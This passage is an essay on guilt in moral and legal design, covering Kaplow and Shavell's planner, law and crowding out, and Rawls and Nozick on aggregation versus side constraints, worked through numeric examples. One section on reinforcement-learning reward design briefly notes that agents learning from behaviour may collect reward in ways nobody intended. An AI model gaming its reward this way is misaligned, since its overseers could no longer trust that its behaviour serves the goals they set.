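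Punishment can keep harmful norms in place. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* gives the example of norms of sexual purity, which people in some cultures punish others for breaking. Suppose a custom lowers the payoff of each of 20 people by 3 units and benefits nobody, while anyone who breaks it loses 4 units in punishment. Each person is better off complying, although the group loses 60 units every time. If the punishment stops, people who care only about their payoff will drop the custom at once. But if v is 3, anyone with an η above 0.5 will keep following it. Bain's report of widows who felt remorse after others had saved them from suttee would be an extreme case of this.

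A society may also teach people more self-sacrifice than everyday life requires. *The whip and the Bible* (2021) presents an economic model in which some people lose utility whenever they fail in a social duty, and the most important problems a group faces determine how much internalisation occurs. If so, people who learned to make sacrifices for a war or a famine may feel just as strong a duty in trivial matters. Gavrilets told NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, that attempts to transfer institutions between countries often fail, and that models of internalisation can help explain why. One possible reason is that a new law can change people's payoffs immediately, while the norms they have internalised change slowly or not at all.

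## Guilt as a cost in the design of a moral code

Upbringing can bind people to norms that help their group and also to norms that help nobody. A society that could choose what its children learn to feel guilty about would have to decide which norms are worth teaching, because the teaching takes effort and makes anyone who later breaks the norm feel worse. In *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, the law and economics scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (2007) imagine a planner who decides how much guilt and virtue people will feel about each kind of act, and who wants to maximise aggregate welfare. Guilt here is the displeasure of breaking a moral rule, and virtue is the pleasure of keeping it. The exercise shows what an ideal moral code would look like if guilt itself counted as a loss.

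### The planner's problem

In each situation a person either commits some act or refrains. The act brings the person a private gain u and does other people harm worth h. Anyone who acts feels guilt g, and anyone who refrains feels virtue v. Acting is therefore worth u − g and refraining is worth v, so a person acts only if:

u > g + v

Suppose a man selling a car could gain 5 by lying about its brakes. If lying would make him feel guilt of 3 and telling the truth would give him a feeling of virtue worth 1, he lies, because his gain of 5 exceeds the combined 4. If the guilt were 4, he would be indifferent, and Kaplow and Shavell assume that indifferent people refrain. If the planner leaves the feelings of guilt and virtue out of welfare, welfare is highest when people act only if u, their gain from the act, is greater than h, the harm to others. The model also treats a failure to help as an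 act, so when someone walks past a drowning man, h is the drowning man's loss.

The planner's task would be easy if people could learn a separate level of guilt for every situation. *Moral Rules and the Moral Sentiments* (Kaplow and Shavell, 2001), a longer version of the work, shows that each harmful act would carry just enough guilt to prevent it, or none if the lesson were too hard to teach. Beneficial acts would carry no guilt, so nobody would ever feel guilty. But parents teach children that lying is wrong, rather than how wrong each possible lie is. Broad lessons are easier to teach, and people perceive the world in categories anyway. Rules with many conditions also make it easy for people to persuade themselves that their own case is an exception. The 2007 model therefore allows only one level of guilt and one level of virtue for each category of acts.

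With averages in place of Kaplow and Shavell's integrals, the welfare that comes from one category is:

W = p[(1 − F)(ū − h̄ − g) + Fv] − a(g) − b(v)

Here p is how often situations of this kind arise, and F is the share of them in which people refrain. In the remaining share, 1 − F, people act, with an average gain of ū and an average harm of h̄. Each person who acts also feels guilt g, a loss that standard economic analysis leaves out. The term Fv is the virtue felt by those who refrain. The last two terms are the inculcation costs, the resources a society uses to teach people to feel guilt and virtue about this kind of act. They are outside the brackets because society incurs them in advance, however often the temptation arises. The planner adds up W for all categories.

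The total guilt that people actually experience, the sum of p(1 − F)g over all categories, also can't exceed G, and total virtue can't exceed V. Kaplow and Shavell's reason for these limits is that people become numb to feelings they have often.

### One hundred lies

An example without virtue or inculcation costs shows how the planner would choose. One hundred people each have a chance to tell a lie.

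| Kind of lie | Number | Gain to the liar (u) | Harm to others (h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 60 | 3 | 8 |
| Tempting | 30 | 7 | 10 |
| Justified | 10 | 10 | 2 |

A woman might tell a justified lie to keep a violent former partner from finding out where she lives, but everyone has learned to feel the same guilt about every lie.

| Guilt (g) | People who lie | Gains minus harm | Guilt felt | Welfare |
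|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −310 | 0 | −310 |
| 3 | 40 | −10 | 120 | −130 |
| 7 | 10 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ideally, only the ten people with justified lies would lie, and they would feel no guilt, so welfare would be 80. The most the planner can achieve is 10, by setting guilt at 7. The difference of 70 is the guilt felt by people whose lies did more good than harm.

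A little guilt can be worse than none. At g = 2, all 100 people still lie and feel guilty, so welfare falls to −510. At g = 6, guilt stops only the minor lies, as it did at g = 3, but the 40 people who still lie feel twice as bad, so welfare is −250. In this example, more guilt raises welfare only when it is enough to stop another group from lying.

Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for a harmful act according to the average harm it does. The average harm here is 8, and if the authorities could detect every lie at no cost, a fine of 8 would work perfectly. It would stop 90 lies, and the other ten people would pay 80 units to the public, so welfare would be 80. Guilt of 8 stops the same lies, but nobody receives what the liars lose. The planner therefore does better with milder guilt that still stops those 90 lies.

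Sometimes the best level of guilt is above the average harm. If the justified lies did harm worth 5, setting guilt at 7 would leave welfare at −20, because each of these lies would do a net 5 units of good but cause the liar 7 units of guilt. The planner would do better to prevent even the justified lies by setting guilt at 10, although the average harm would be only 8.3. A limit on how much guilt people can feel can have the same effect. If the 100 people in the original example could feel no more than 60 units of guilt in total, a level of 7 would be impossible, and the best code would again set guilt at 10. Nobody feels guilt under that code, the strictest in the table, because nobody breaks it.

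The cost of teaching guilt usually makes a milder code optimal. Kaplow and Shavell give an example in which the private gain from an act varies between −1 and 1, values near 0 are the most common, and the average harm is 1. If teaching were free, the planner would set guilt at 1, which would stop everyone. With the costs they assume, the best level is 0.5, and people commit the act in one situation out of eight, compared with one in two if they had learned no guilt.

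The planner could also teach an exception, as societies do when they excuse violence in self-defence. In the example, an exception for justified lies would add up to 70 units of welfare, but some people with tempting lies would persuade themselves that it covered their lies too. Each of those lies would reduce welfare by 3 units, so without counting the effort of teaching it, the exception would still be an improvement if up to 23 of the 30 tempting lies were told.

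### Guilt for rare wrongs, virtue for rare good deeds

Guilt and virtue of equal strength give people the same incentive not to lie, but liars feel the guilt and honest people feel the virtue. To stop the minor and tempting lies, the planner could use guilt of 7, and the ten people who still lied would feel 70 units of it. If the planner used virtue of 7 instead, the 90 honest people would feel 630 units. Since virtue is pleasant, the formula would then put welfare at 710, which seems to be a reason to teach people to feel virtuous whenever they tell the truth. Kaplow and Shavell avoid this result by assuming that virtue takes enough resources to teach, or is scarce enough, that nobody would teach it just for the pleasure. If people used up their limited capacity for virtue on not lying, little would be left to encourage conduct that is harder to bring about.

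Suppose instead that 100 people could each donate a kidney to a stranger, and that an incentive of 7 units would persuade five of them. If the incentive is a feeling of virtue, the five donors feel 35 units of it in total. If it is guilt, the 95 people who don't donate feel 665 units in total. Guilt is therefore better suited to wrongs that most people can learn to avoid, and virtue to good conduct that few people can be persuaded to attempt.

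Kaplow and Shavell think ordinary morality roughly follows this pattern. People tend to feel guilty if they push into a queue, but they don't feel especially virtuous for waiting their turn. People who make great sacrifices for others feel virtuous and win praise, while everyone else doesn't feel very guilty for keeping most of their money. This also gives utilitarians an answer to the complaint that their theory demands too much. It would be good if people in rich countries gave away most of their income. But if a moral code made them feel guilty for not doing so, most would still keep the money and suffer the guilt, so a utilitarian planner would praise the giving instead of requiring it.

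This match is weak evidence that morality evolved or developed to serve welfare. People may feel guilty when they do worse than others expect and proud when they do better, which would produce the same pattern even in a society whose norms benefited nobody. Kaplow and Shavell expect only a rough match, because parents and religious groups care most about their own families and members, and biological evolution favours survival over welfare.

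The model implies that guilt is worth teaching only for acts that harm others, but people also feel guilty about overeating or failing to save, which seem to harm nobody else. Kaplow and Shavell reply that a person's present self can harm their future self. This is a reasonable account of self-control, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost anything people disapprove of could harm somebody's future self.

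### When to repeal a rule and when to enforce it

Laws can also make people feel guilty. Ayres, Bankman and Hemel distinguish the guilt people feel about an act whether or not it is illegal from the extra guilt they feel because it breaks the law (*The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, 2025; published in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, 2026).

In the main example, everyone is alike. Dropping litter is worth 3 to the person who does it and does 6 of harm to other people. A law against littering would cost 1 to pass and add 1 to the guilt of anyone who broke it, and no police would enforce it. The table shows how the effect of the law depends on how much guilt people would feel about littering without it.

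| Guilt without the law | Conduct without the law | Conduct with the law | Effect of the law on welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Litter | Litter | −2 |
| 2 | Litter | Don't litter | +4 |
| 3 | Don't litter | Don't litter | −1 |

In the first row, people go on littering and feel worse about it. In the second, the extra guilt is just enough to stop them. The gain is the avoided net harm of 3 and guilt of 2, minus the cost of passing the law. In the third, people would not have littered even without the law, so passing it is a waste. If a law like the one in the first row already exists, repealing it raises welfare by sparing people the extra guilt.

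Ayres and colleagues apply this to New York's buses, where about half of riders don't pay the fare. The city could raise the fine, hire more inspectors, or stop charging, in which case nobody would have a fare to feel guilty about. Texting while driving is the opposite case. Many people already consider it very wrong, so a ban that stopped them would prevent accidents and spare them the guilt.

The bus example is less convincing, because the people who don't pay are probably those who feel least guilty about it. Free buses might therefore relieve very little guilt, and the city would have to replace the lost fares. Ayres and colleagues also count as a cost the resentment that law-abiding people feel, which free buses would end. Their framework identifies what the city should measure, but they don't estimate any of these quantities for New York.

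They also ask when enforcement is worth paying for. Suppose the fine for littering is 5, and each unit spent on enforcement raises the chance of catching an offender by 10 percentage points. To deter littering, the expected fine must cover the gain of 3 minus the guilt.

| Total guilt | Spending needed to stop littering | Loss that stopping it would prevent | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3 | Don't enforce |
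| 2 | 2 | 5 | Enforce |
| 3 | 0 | — | No enforcement needed |

Moderate guilt makes enforcement cheaper and more valuable, while strong guilt makes it unnecessary. The economist Murat Mungan has suggested that getting caught may relieve guilt. If getting caught relieved 1 unit of guilt in the second row, the threat of a fine would deter people less, and stopping the littering would require spending 2.5. The relief would benefit only people who kept littering and got caught.

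### Philosophers who count the cost of teaching

Philosophers had already asked which moral code would be best to teach when Kaplow and Shavell expressed the question as a formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) defines full rule consequentialism as the view that rules are selected only by how good their consequences are, and that those rules determine which acts are wrong. An older version of the entry names the philosopher Richard Brandt and the economist John Harsanyi as the most prominent among writers often classed as rule consequentialists. Kaplow and Shavell say that Brandt examined what an optimal moral system would be like, though less explicitly than they do.

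*Ideal Code, Real World* (Hooker, 2000) judges a code by the expected value of people in general internalising it, compared with any alternative, so the cost of teaching the code counts. If one code would do 100 units of good but cost 60 to teach, and a simpler one would do 80 and cost 10, the simpler code is better by 70 to 40. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* argues against teaching everyone to make each decision by impartially comparing the consequences, because getting people to be that impartial would have "enormous costs". Some philosophers also argue that people couldn't trust one another enough in such a society, because they need firm assurance that others won't attack them, rob them or break promises.

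Kaplow and Shavell explain why a society doesn't simply teach the Golden Rule, which tells people to consider how everything they do affects others. Young children couldn't apply it, and adults would miscalculate in their own favour. Many people would still do harm, and their guilt about minor matters would use up the limited supply of guilt that the planner needed for serious ones.

When Kaplow and Shavell assess a moral code, they subtract the guilt that people feel long after the lesson as well as the burden of teaching it. Hooker's test seems to allow for this guilt, since someone who has internalised a rule is likely to feel guilty about breaking it. According to Kaplow and Shavell, Brandt suggested that people who rightly follow the stronger of two conflicting obligations still feel some compunction about the weaker one. If so, the woman who lies to her former partner may feel guilty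 even if she is sure she was right.

The theories also disagree about whether her lie was wrong. Kaplow and Shavell judge acts by welfare and treat the code as a tool, so her lie is still a good act, even though the best available code makes her feel guilty about it. For a rule consequentialist, her lie is wrong if the best code has no exception for her case. That is hard to believe, and a rule consequentialist would probably answer that the best code does have an exception, because people can easily learn one for lies told to escape violence. Whether the best code includes that exception then depends partly on how hard it would be to teach and how often people would abuse it.

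One of Hooker's cases raises a different problem. Ten people fall off a ship, and each of the ten people still on deck can easily throw in one lifejacket. If everyone had learned the best code, each would throw one, and teaching a more demanding rule would gain nothing. But if only one person on deck acts, that person seems to have done all that the code requires after throwing one lifejacket, with nine people still in the water. The problem arises because the code is chosen by what would happen if people in general had internalised it. Kaplow and Shavell's planner expects some people to break the rules and counts the harm they do, so the planner would have a reason to teach people to make up for those who do nothing.

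### Is guilt only a loss?

The welfare formula subtracts guilt, g, as it would any other pain. In their 2001 paper, Kaplow and Shavell say the model can also describe people who don't think about guilt. Some may just ask what is right and do it. For them, g measures how much they would have to gain before they would do wrong. This reading helps the model predict conduct, but it weakens the case for subtracting g from welfare. If the ten people with justified lies were hard to tempt but felt no distress afterwards, there would be no guilt to subtract, and welfare at g = 7 would be 80. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledge that motives of this kind raise questions about what well-being means.

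*Do Good Citizens Need Good Laws?* (Gilbert and Hayashi, 2021) examines the same issue with a driver who may injure a pedestrian. Suppose an injury causes the pedestrian a loss of 100. If the driver is selfish, the law should make her pay damages of 100, so that she takes the right amount of care. Now suppose she learns to feel distress worth 40 whenever she injures someone. If lawmakers count her distress, the total loss from an accident is 140, and they still need damages of 100 to make her take all of it into account. They can lower the damages to 60 only by ignoring the distress that they wanted her to feel. Gilbert and Hayashi call this the virtue paradox.

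With damages of 100, the driver's conscience still makes her more careful than a selfish driver, so she has fewer accidents. Gilbert and Hayashi see more promise in habits or moral commitments that make people behave as if they hated causing harm, without the distress. Damages of 60 would then be enough, and lawmakers wouldn't have to ignore anything. But it is unclear how often such commitments come without distress, because in the earlier evidence on learned aversions, people's bodies reacted even to harm they knew was pretend.

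Guilt can also have good effects that the formula omits. Ayres and colleagues note that it may lead people to confess. They also describe the philosopher Stephen Darwall's view that remorse, in which a wrongdoer shares the victim's hurt, invites forgiveness. Such effects could change the planner's choice. If guilty liars undid half the harm of their lies with no loss to themselves, welfare would be 30 at g = 3 and 20 at g = 7, so the milder level would now be better.

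Gilbert and Hayashi also doubt that economics can compare welfare before and after people's preferences change. If Adam prefers reading today and running tomorrow, and gets what he wants on both days, his preferences don't show which day is better for him. Likewise, the welfare levels of −310 without guilt and 10 with it belong to people with different consciences. Kaplow and Shavell's planner needs a common scale, and could get one by defining welfare as how people's lives feel to them rather than whether they get what they want. But this is a philosophical choice, built into the model without a defense.

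### Can anyone choose how guilty people feel?

In the lying example, the planner sets guilt at 7 and everybody feels 7, but in reality some people are far more prone to guilt than others. Kaplow and Shavell say that differences between people would not greatly alter their conclusions, but they can change the best level of guilt a good deal. Suppose that half the people feel only half the guilt they have learned, and that both halves face the same mix of lies. If the planner teaches a level of 7, the less sensitive half feel 3.5 and go on telling tempting lies, and welfare falls from 10 to −70. The planner does best by teaching a level of 14, which raises welfare to 5. The less sensitive half then feel 7 and tell only justified lies, but the sensitive half never lie, even when they should, because the level was raised to deter the others.

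No single planner controls the teaching of guilt, either. Kaplow and Shavell compare people's capacity for guilt to a shared pasture. A church that makes its members feel guilty about their diet uses up some of the guilt that might have kept them honest in business, but the church doesn't bear that loss. If families, religious institutions and the government all behave this way, together they will teach too much guilt about too many things. Posner and Rasmusen (1999), in *Creating and Enforcing Norms*, list guilt as one of six kinds of sanction for breaking a norm, and link the difficulty of creating or changing a norm to the kind of sanction that supports it.

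Governments may have some influence through the law. *Guilt Used for Lawmaking is Heterogeneous and Dynamically Dependent*, a 2026 response to Ayres and colleagues, criticizes them for treating guilt about breaking the law as separate from guilt about doing wrong. It cites research suggesting that an act's legality modestly affects how people judge it morally. In a 1960s survey, people who didn't think heavy smoking was morally wrong said they would change their minds if the legislature made it a crime. The survey is weak evidence, because people often mispredict how their views will change.

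If the response is right, a law that fails at first may succeed later. In the first row of the littering table, the law lowered welfare by 2. If it raised the guilt people felt about littering itself from 1 to 2 by the following year, they would stop, which would save 4 that year. But if this guilt rose only to 1.5, they would keep littering and feel even worse. The response's conclusion that lawmakers who ignore this effect will pass too few laws holds only if the added guilt changes what people do.

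### When a fine weakens guilt

Ayres and colleagues' basic model adds the expected fine to the guilt, so a fine can only strengthen the deterrent. But a fine may instead weaken the inner motive, an effect economists call crowding out. In the best-known example, reported by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini in 2000, parents at Israeli day-care centres came late more often after the centres introduced a small fine for lateness. The fine gave parents an incentive to be on time, but they may also have wrongly taken it as a price that entitled them to be late.

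Ayres and colleagues also describe evidence that points the other way. Patricia Funk studied Swiss cantons that abolished compulsory voting between the early 1970s and the mid-1990s. Turnout fell, although the fine for not voting had typically been less than a dollar. If the law had been crowding out people's sense of duty, abolishing it might have raised turnout. David Hyman studied American laws that require bystanders to help someone in serious danger, and found no sign that they changed how often people made safe rescues. Most research on crowding out concerns private payments and penalties, so it may not apply to laws, which can express a public judgment that something is wrong.

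The lying example shows why the size of the fine matters. Suppose guilt is 7, the authorities can catch every liar for free, and any fine lowers guilt to 5.

| Fine | Guilt | People who lie | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | 40 | −210 |
| 2 | 5 | 10 | 30 |

A fine of 1 reduces the deterrent effect of guilt by more than the fine itself deters, so people tell the tempting lies again. A fine of 2 makes up for the lost guilt, and welfare is higher than before because somebody receives the money, whereas guilt benefits nobody. Ayres and colleagues similarly argue that crowding out spares some guilt for people who break a rule whatever the law says. They add that crowding out virtue has no such advantage, because it only takes away a pleasure. Catching liars is expensive, while guilt works without detection. A fine that crowds out guilt may therefore be a good policy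 for late parents, whom the staff see arriving, and a poor one for lies that nobody else knows about.

### Guilt felt by people who did nothing wrong

At the planner's best level, ten people feel guilty about lies that did more good than harm, while the prospect of guilt keeps others from telling 90 harmful ones. This resembles convicting innocent people to frighten criminals. One difference is that the ten people's guilt is a side effect of a lesson taught to everyone, not the means of preventing the 90 lies. The people who might have told those lies are deterred by the guilt they would feel themselves, and would be even if the ten felt nothing. The doctrine of double effect might therefore permit the ten people's guilt.

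Kaplow and Shavell's welfare function can also describe one representative person, who sometimes has a good reason to lie and at other times would be the one deceived. This person gains more from other people's honesty than they lose through occasional undeserved guilt. The reply works less well for the woman with the violent former partner, who may have to lie every week. It also leaves open whether other people's gains can make up for her loss.

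If the planner counted undeserved guilt at 1.15 times its size, which might seem fairer, welfare at g = 7 would fall just below zero, and the best level would rise to 10. The woman would then feel no guilt, but only because the prospect of it would stop her from lying to protect herself. She would lose a choice that was worth 8 units of welfare.

Other people can sometimes do better than the planner. If friends who knew the facts could halve the guilt of the ten by telling them they had done the right thing, welfare would rise from 10 to 45, and the other 90 people would have no more reason to lie than before. This works only if the friends can distinguish justified lies from tempting ones. If people tempted to lie expected that a good enough story would get them the same comfort, the prospect of guilt would no longer stop them.

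## Total welfare against harm to one person

The planner, who aims to maximise aggregate welfare, sets guilt at 7 and accepts the undeserved guilt of ten people because preventing 90 harmful lies does more good than sparing them. Anyone who trains a learner to care about several people faces a similar choice, because the reward r is a single number and the trainer has to decide how to combine those people's gains and losses into it.

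Suppose six farmers live along a stream. A dam would give five of them 3 units of welfare each but flood the field of the sixth, Elsa, who would lose 10. The table shows the result of applying four rules to the dam, assuming that all six farmers start at 0.

| Rule | Calculation | Build the dam? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the sum | 15 − 10 = +5 | Yes |
| Count losses double | 15 − 20 = −5 | No |
| Maximise the welfare of the worst-off | Lowest level falls from 0 to −10 | No |
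| Never flood land without the owner's consent | None needed | No |

The dam would give five farmers 3 units each and take 10 from Elsa. If an agent weights losses by λ, the dam is worth 15 − 10λ, so the agent refuses to build it once λ exceeds 1.5. An agent that counts losses double would build it if seven farmers gained 3 each, because 21 is more than 20. An agent that protects the worst-off would build it even for five farmers if Elsa had 50 units and the others had 10, because the lowest level would rise from 10 to 13 and Elsa would still have 40.

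The ban on flooding is a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to a person, no matter how much others would benefit in total. It protects Elsa however rich she is and however many farmers would gain. But it covers only some ways of making her worse off. It would not forbid the others from opening a shop that took 10 units of trade from hers.

A designer can also choose a rule between maximizing total welfare and maximizing the welfare of the worst-off person. Xu and Lemlouma (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on an objective that shifts from total welfare towards fairness as a parameter α increases. In the standard formula, a person with welfare u contributes u^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log u when α is 1. If all six farmers start at 20, the dam leaves five of them at 23 and Elsa at 10. An agent with α = 0 maximizes total welfare, so it builds the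 dam. With α = 1 it still builds the dam, because the total of the logs rises slightly, from 17.97 to 17.98. With α = 2 it does not build it, because the total falls from −0.30 to −0.32.

The trade-off between total welfare and harm to one person does not arise for a learner whose reward depends on only one person's welfare. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that maximising the sum is the same as maximising the minimum when there is only one agent. With several agents, a fair procedure may not produce a fair result. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (2026) describes three agents who jointly choose between two options. One option benefits two of them, and the other benefits only the third. If each benefit is worth 1, the policies compare as follows.

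| Policy | Each of the two | The third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose the option that benefits two | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose each option half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Give each agent control of a third of the probability | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.67 |

### One victim or six

Now suppose the farmers can rebuild the dam every season and choose which field it floods. Over six seasons, they could take turns or flood Elsa's field every time.

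| Arrangement | Elsa | Each of the others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different field each season | +5 | +5 | 30 |
| Elsa's field every season | −60 | +18 | 30 |

An agent that maximises the sum has no reason to prefer either arrangement. Taking turns leaves everyone better off than having no dam, so all six farmers might agree to it, and their consent would satisfy the side constraint.

An agent that protects the worst-off may still reject taking turns if it judges each season separately. Someone would lose 10 every season, so the agent never builds the dam, and every farmer ends up 5 units worse off than they could have been. If the agent compares totals over six seasons instead, the lowest total rises from 0 to 5, so it accepts. An agent that counts losses double makes the same decision in each case.

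To share out the losses, an agent also needs a record of who has already borne them. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds the rewards accumulated so far to the information the agent uses to choose. Without that record, an agent might flood the same field repeatedly, because its information would be the same each season.

### Why a large penalty is not a constraint

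A designer might try to protect Elsa by subtracting 100 from the agent's reward whenever it floods a field without consent. If the penalty includes her loss, the agent refuses to build the dam when 99 people would gain 1 each but builds it when 101 would. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only raises the number of people needed to 1,001. In a village of 80 people who could each gain at most 1, the penalty of 100 would be as effective as a constraint against flooding without consent. The two would differ only if the agent faced more people or higher stakes than the designer had expected.

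Benefits to any number of people could not outweigh an infinite penalty, but such a penalty works badly when outcomes are uncertain. If every way of storing water carries some risk of a flood, every option has an expected value of minus infinity, and the agent ranks a risk of one in two the same as a risk of one in a million. The designer could instead remove forbidden acts before the agent compares its options, but would have to decide how likely a flood must be for an act to be forbidden.

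*Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) compares explicit rules of this kind with moral preferences that agents learn from people's behaviour. Rules are easier to oversee, but designers struggle to define terms such as "harm", and rules can conflict. In one of Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot caught between two of its laws endangers its human colleagues. Agents that learn from behaviour adapt better to new situations, but they may collect reward in ways nobody intended. Tennant and colleagues favour combining the two, for example by writing a moral principle into the reward and letting the agent learn how to act on it.

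The psychological models of learned aversion also produce penalties rather than constraints, because finite punishments can produce only a finite aversion. Someone who never thinks of an act, like Ravi in the queue, might behave as if a constraint ruled it out, but only until somebody suggested it.

### Rawls and Nozick on separate persons

The philosopher John Rawls (1958) argued in *Justice as Fairness* that adding up welfare is the wrong way to decide what is just, because fairness is the fundamental idea in justice and classical utilitarianism can't account for it. For example, a utilitarian can condemn slavery on the ground that slaves lose more than slaveholders gain, but this still counts the slaveholders' gains in favour of slavery. Rawls thought those gains should not count at all, because they come from a practice that the slaves could not have accepted as fair.

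In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that utilitarianism wrongly applies a principle that makes sense for one person to a whole society. Someone who has a tooth out accepts pain now for comfort later, and the comfort makes up for the pain because the same person has both. But a person harmed for the benefit of others doesn't receive their gains. Rawls concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons" (quoted in a University at Buffalo reading guide).

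Rawls proposed that people should choose principles of justice as if they didn't know what position they would have in society. He argued that they would first secure equal basic liberties for everyone, then allow inequalities only if these made the worst-off as well off as possible. The rule in the table that protects the worst-off is a simplified version of this idea.

Robert Nozick also began from the separateness of persons, but in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) he used it to defend side constraints. He argued that only individual people exist, and that society is not a further being that benefits when one person makes a sacrifice for others. Using one person to benefit the rest, in his view, simply uses that person. Essential Scholars (2022) explains that, for Nozick, people give meaning to their lives by shaping them according to an overall plan, and side constraints protect their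 capacity to do so.

The two philosophers disagree about taxes. Suppose a tax lowers a rich person's welfare by 10 units and raises the welfare of five poor people by 3 units each. A rule that protects the worst-off supports the tax. Nozick would reject it because he thought a state was legitimate only if it did no more than protect life, liberty, property and contract, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* explains.

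Nozick also distinguished respecting rights from minimising violations of them. Notes for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* discuss a sheriff who can save ten innocent orphans only by executing another innocent person. The execution would be right if the sheriff's goal were to have as few innocent people killed as possible, but in Nozick's view the sheriff may not carry it out. According to the notes, this doesn't give the sheriff conflicting duties, because the constraint forbids the sheriff to kill and no other constraint requires the sheriff to prevent every killing by others.

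A designer who writes penalties has to make the same distinction. If an agent loses 100 units for every killing that anyone commits, it will kill one person to prevent ten killings, because −100 is better than −1,000. If it loses 100 only for its own killings, it no longer has this reason to kill. But it might still kill one person today to avoid killing two tomorrow, and a side constraint would forbid that too.

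### Replies in defence of adding

Defenders of aggregation answer that adding up welfare is a way of treating people equally. Suppose a doctor can relieve either five patients of 3 units of pain each or one patient of 10. A doctor who adds up the pain helps the five, giving every unit the same weight whoever feels it. A doctor who helps the one instead seems to give the others' pain less weight because it is spread across five people. This shows that aggregation is impartial, but relief for the five still does nothing to compensate the one, which was Rawls's complaint.

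The rule that protects the worst-off would reject a dam that brought five farmers 1,000 units each if Elsa was already the worst-off and lost 0.01 units. Anyone who finds this unacceptable must allow some trade-off between people, but need not weigh everyone's gains and losses equally.

In the 1950s, before Rawls published his own version, the economist John Harsanyi argued for aggregation by imagining a choice made without knowing one's position. A person equally likely to be any of the six farmers would have five chances in six of gaining 3 and one chance in six of losing 10. The average result is a gain of 0.83, so by Harsanyi's reasoning a rational person would choose the dam. Rawls replied that people who had no idea of the odds, and whose whole lives were at stake, would have reason to guard against the worst result. If the farmers drew lots once to choose a permanent victim, each would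 have an expected gain of 5 over the six seasons, the same as if they took turns, but one farmer would end up at −60.

Utilitarians also object that cases like the sheriff's are unrealistic. The Pomona notes point out that this case leaves out the other bad effects of executing an innocent person and assumes that nothing else could save the orphans. Utilitarians say their theory would not recommend violating rights in realistic cases. If the sheriff had no alternative, they would accept that losing one life is better than losing ten. Nozick answers that people don't think about rights this way.

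Another objection is that separateness doesn't justify a constraint as strict as Nozick's. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he moves without justification from "to some extent" to "entirely". Elsa's separateness might be a reason to count her loss double, but not a reason to protect her no matter how much others would gain. Nozick left open whether people may break a constraint to avert a catastrophe. A constraint with that exception could still differ from a large penalty, because small benefits could count for nothing against it, however many people received them. If a million people each gained a moment's pleasure, the total would outweigh any smaller penalty, but it would not avert a catastrophe.

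### Learning whose welfare counts

Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, modelled how people might learn to trade one person's welfare against another's. In their basic model, the value a person places on an outcome is:

U = sR₀ + (1 − s)(a₁R₁ + a₂R₂ + …)

Here R₀ is the person's own welfare, R₁ and R₂ are other people's, and s is the weight the person puts on themselves. Each other person's weight, a, depends on general principles, so people don't have to learn a separate weight for everyone they meet. Someone may count for more because they are a relative, a member of the same group, a friend who returns favours, a member of a wider cooperative community, or simply a person. Feelings for a particular individual can also raise or lower their weight.

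Suppose Elsa's brother, whom the dam would not affect, must decide whether to build it. He gives everyone a weight of 0.2 and relatives an extra 0.3, so Elsa's weight is 0.5. To him the dam is worth 15 × 0.2 − 10 × 0.5 = −2, before he multiplies by 1 − s, so he refuses to build it. If all six farmers were strangers to him, it would be worth 0.2 × (15 − 10) = +1, and he would build it. The model therefore represents a concern about who loses, but not an objection to making one stranger bear the whole loss. In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues add moral rules by subtracting a penalty, which is a weight multiplied by how badly an act breaks a rule. The penalty is finite, so a large enough benefit could outweigh it.

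The learner infers other people's weights from their choices. A girl who sees her mother help an aunt rather than a neighbour can infer that her mother cares more about relatives, and predict how her mother would treat a cousin. The girl then moves her own weights towards those of the people she values. If she values her mother four times as much as a teacher, and her mother gives strangers a weight of 0.1 while the teacher gives them 0.6, the best compromise is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that punishment from someone she loves could also change her values in this way, as well as discourage the act.

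People can also change their principles to fit their feelings. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn has learned to give black people little moral weight, but he grows attached to Jim, who has escaped from slavery. He can resolve the inconsistency by giving more weight to people outside his own group. The model treats the inconsistency as an error signal, similar in role to a prediction error.

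Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 agents in two groups, who at first cared mostly about relatives and their own group. The agents' values hardly changed when 5 percent of them formed a new attachment to a randomly chosen agent in each generation, but became mostly impartial within three generations when 25 percent did. The change took about ten generations if agents formed attachments mainly with those they already met often. If agents had no tendency to bring their principles into line with their feelings, their values changed little or not at all.

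These are simulations without human data, and the researchers chose how often attachments formed. In the model, hatred of one person can also narrow someone's values. A wider circle of concern doesn't necessarily protect individuals from sacrifice, since an agent that gave all six farmers equal weight would build the dam.

### Four kinds of people

Lugrin, Hu and Ruff (2025), in *A computational account of multiple motives guiding context-dependent prosocial behavior*, measured how people weigh total welfare against another person's loss when real money is at stake. Two players each earned between 2 and 10 points. Player A could then take a bonus of 2, 4 or 6 points and leave Player B with nothing, or decline it and let both players keep what they had earned. In some rounds, taking the bonus destroyed Player B's points. In others, a lottery had already destroyed them, and Player A could restore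 them by giving up the bonus.

Leaving aside the difference between these two versions, the researchers' model gives the value of declining the bonus, compared with taking it, as:

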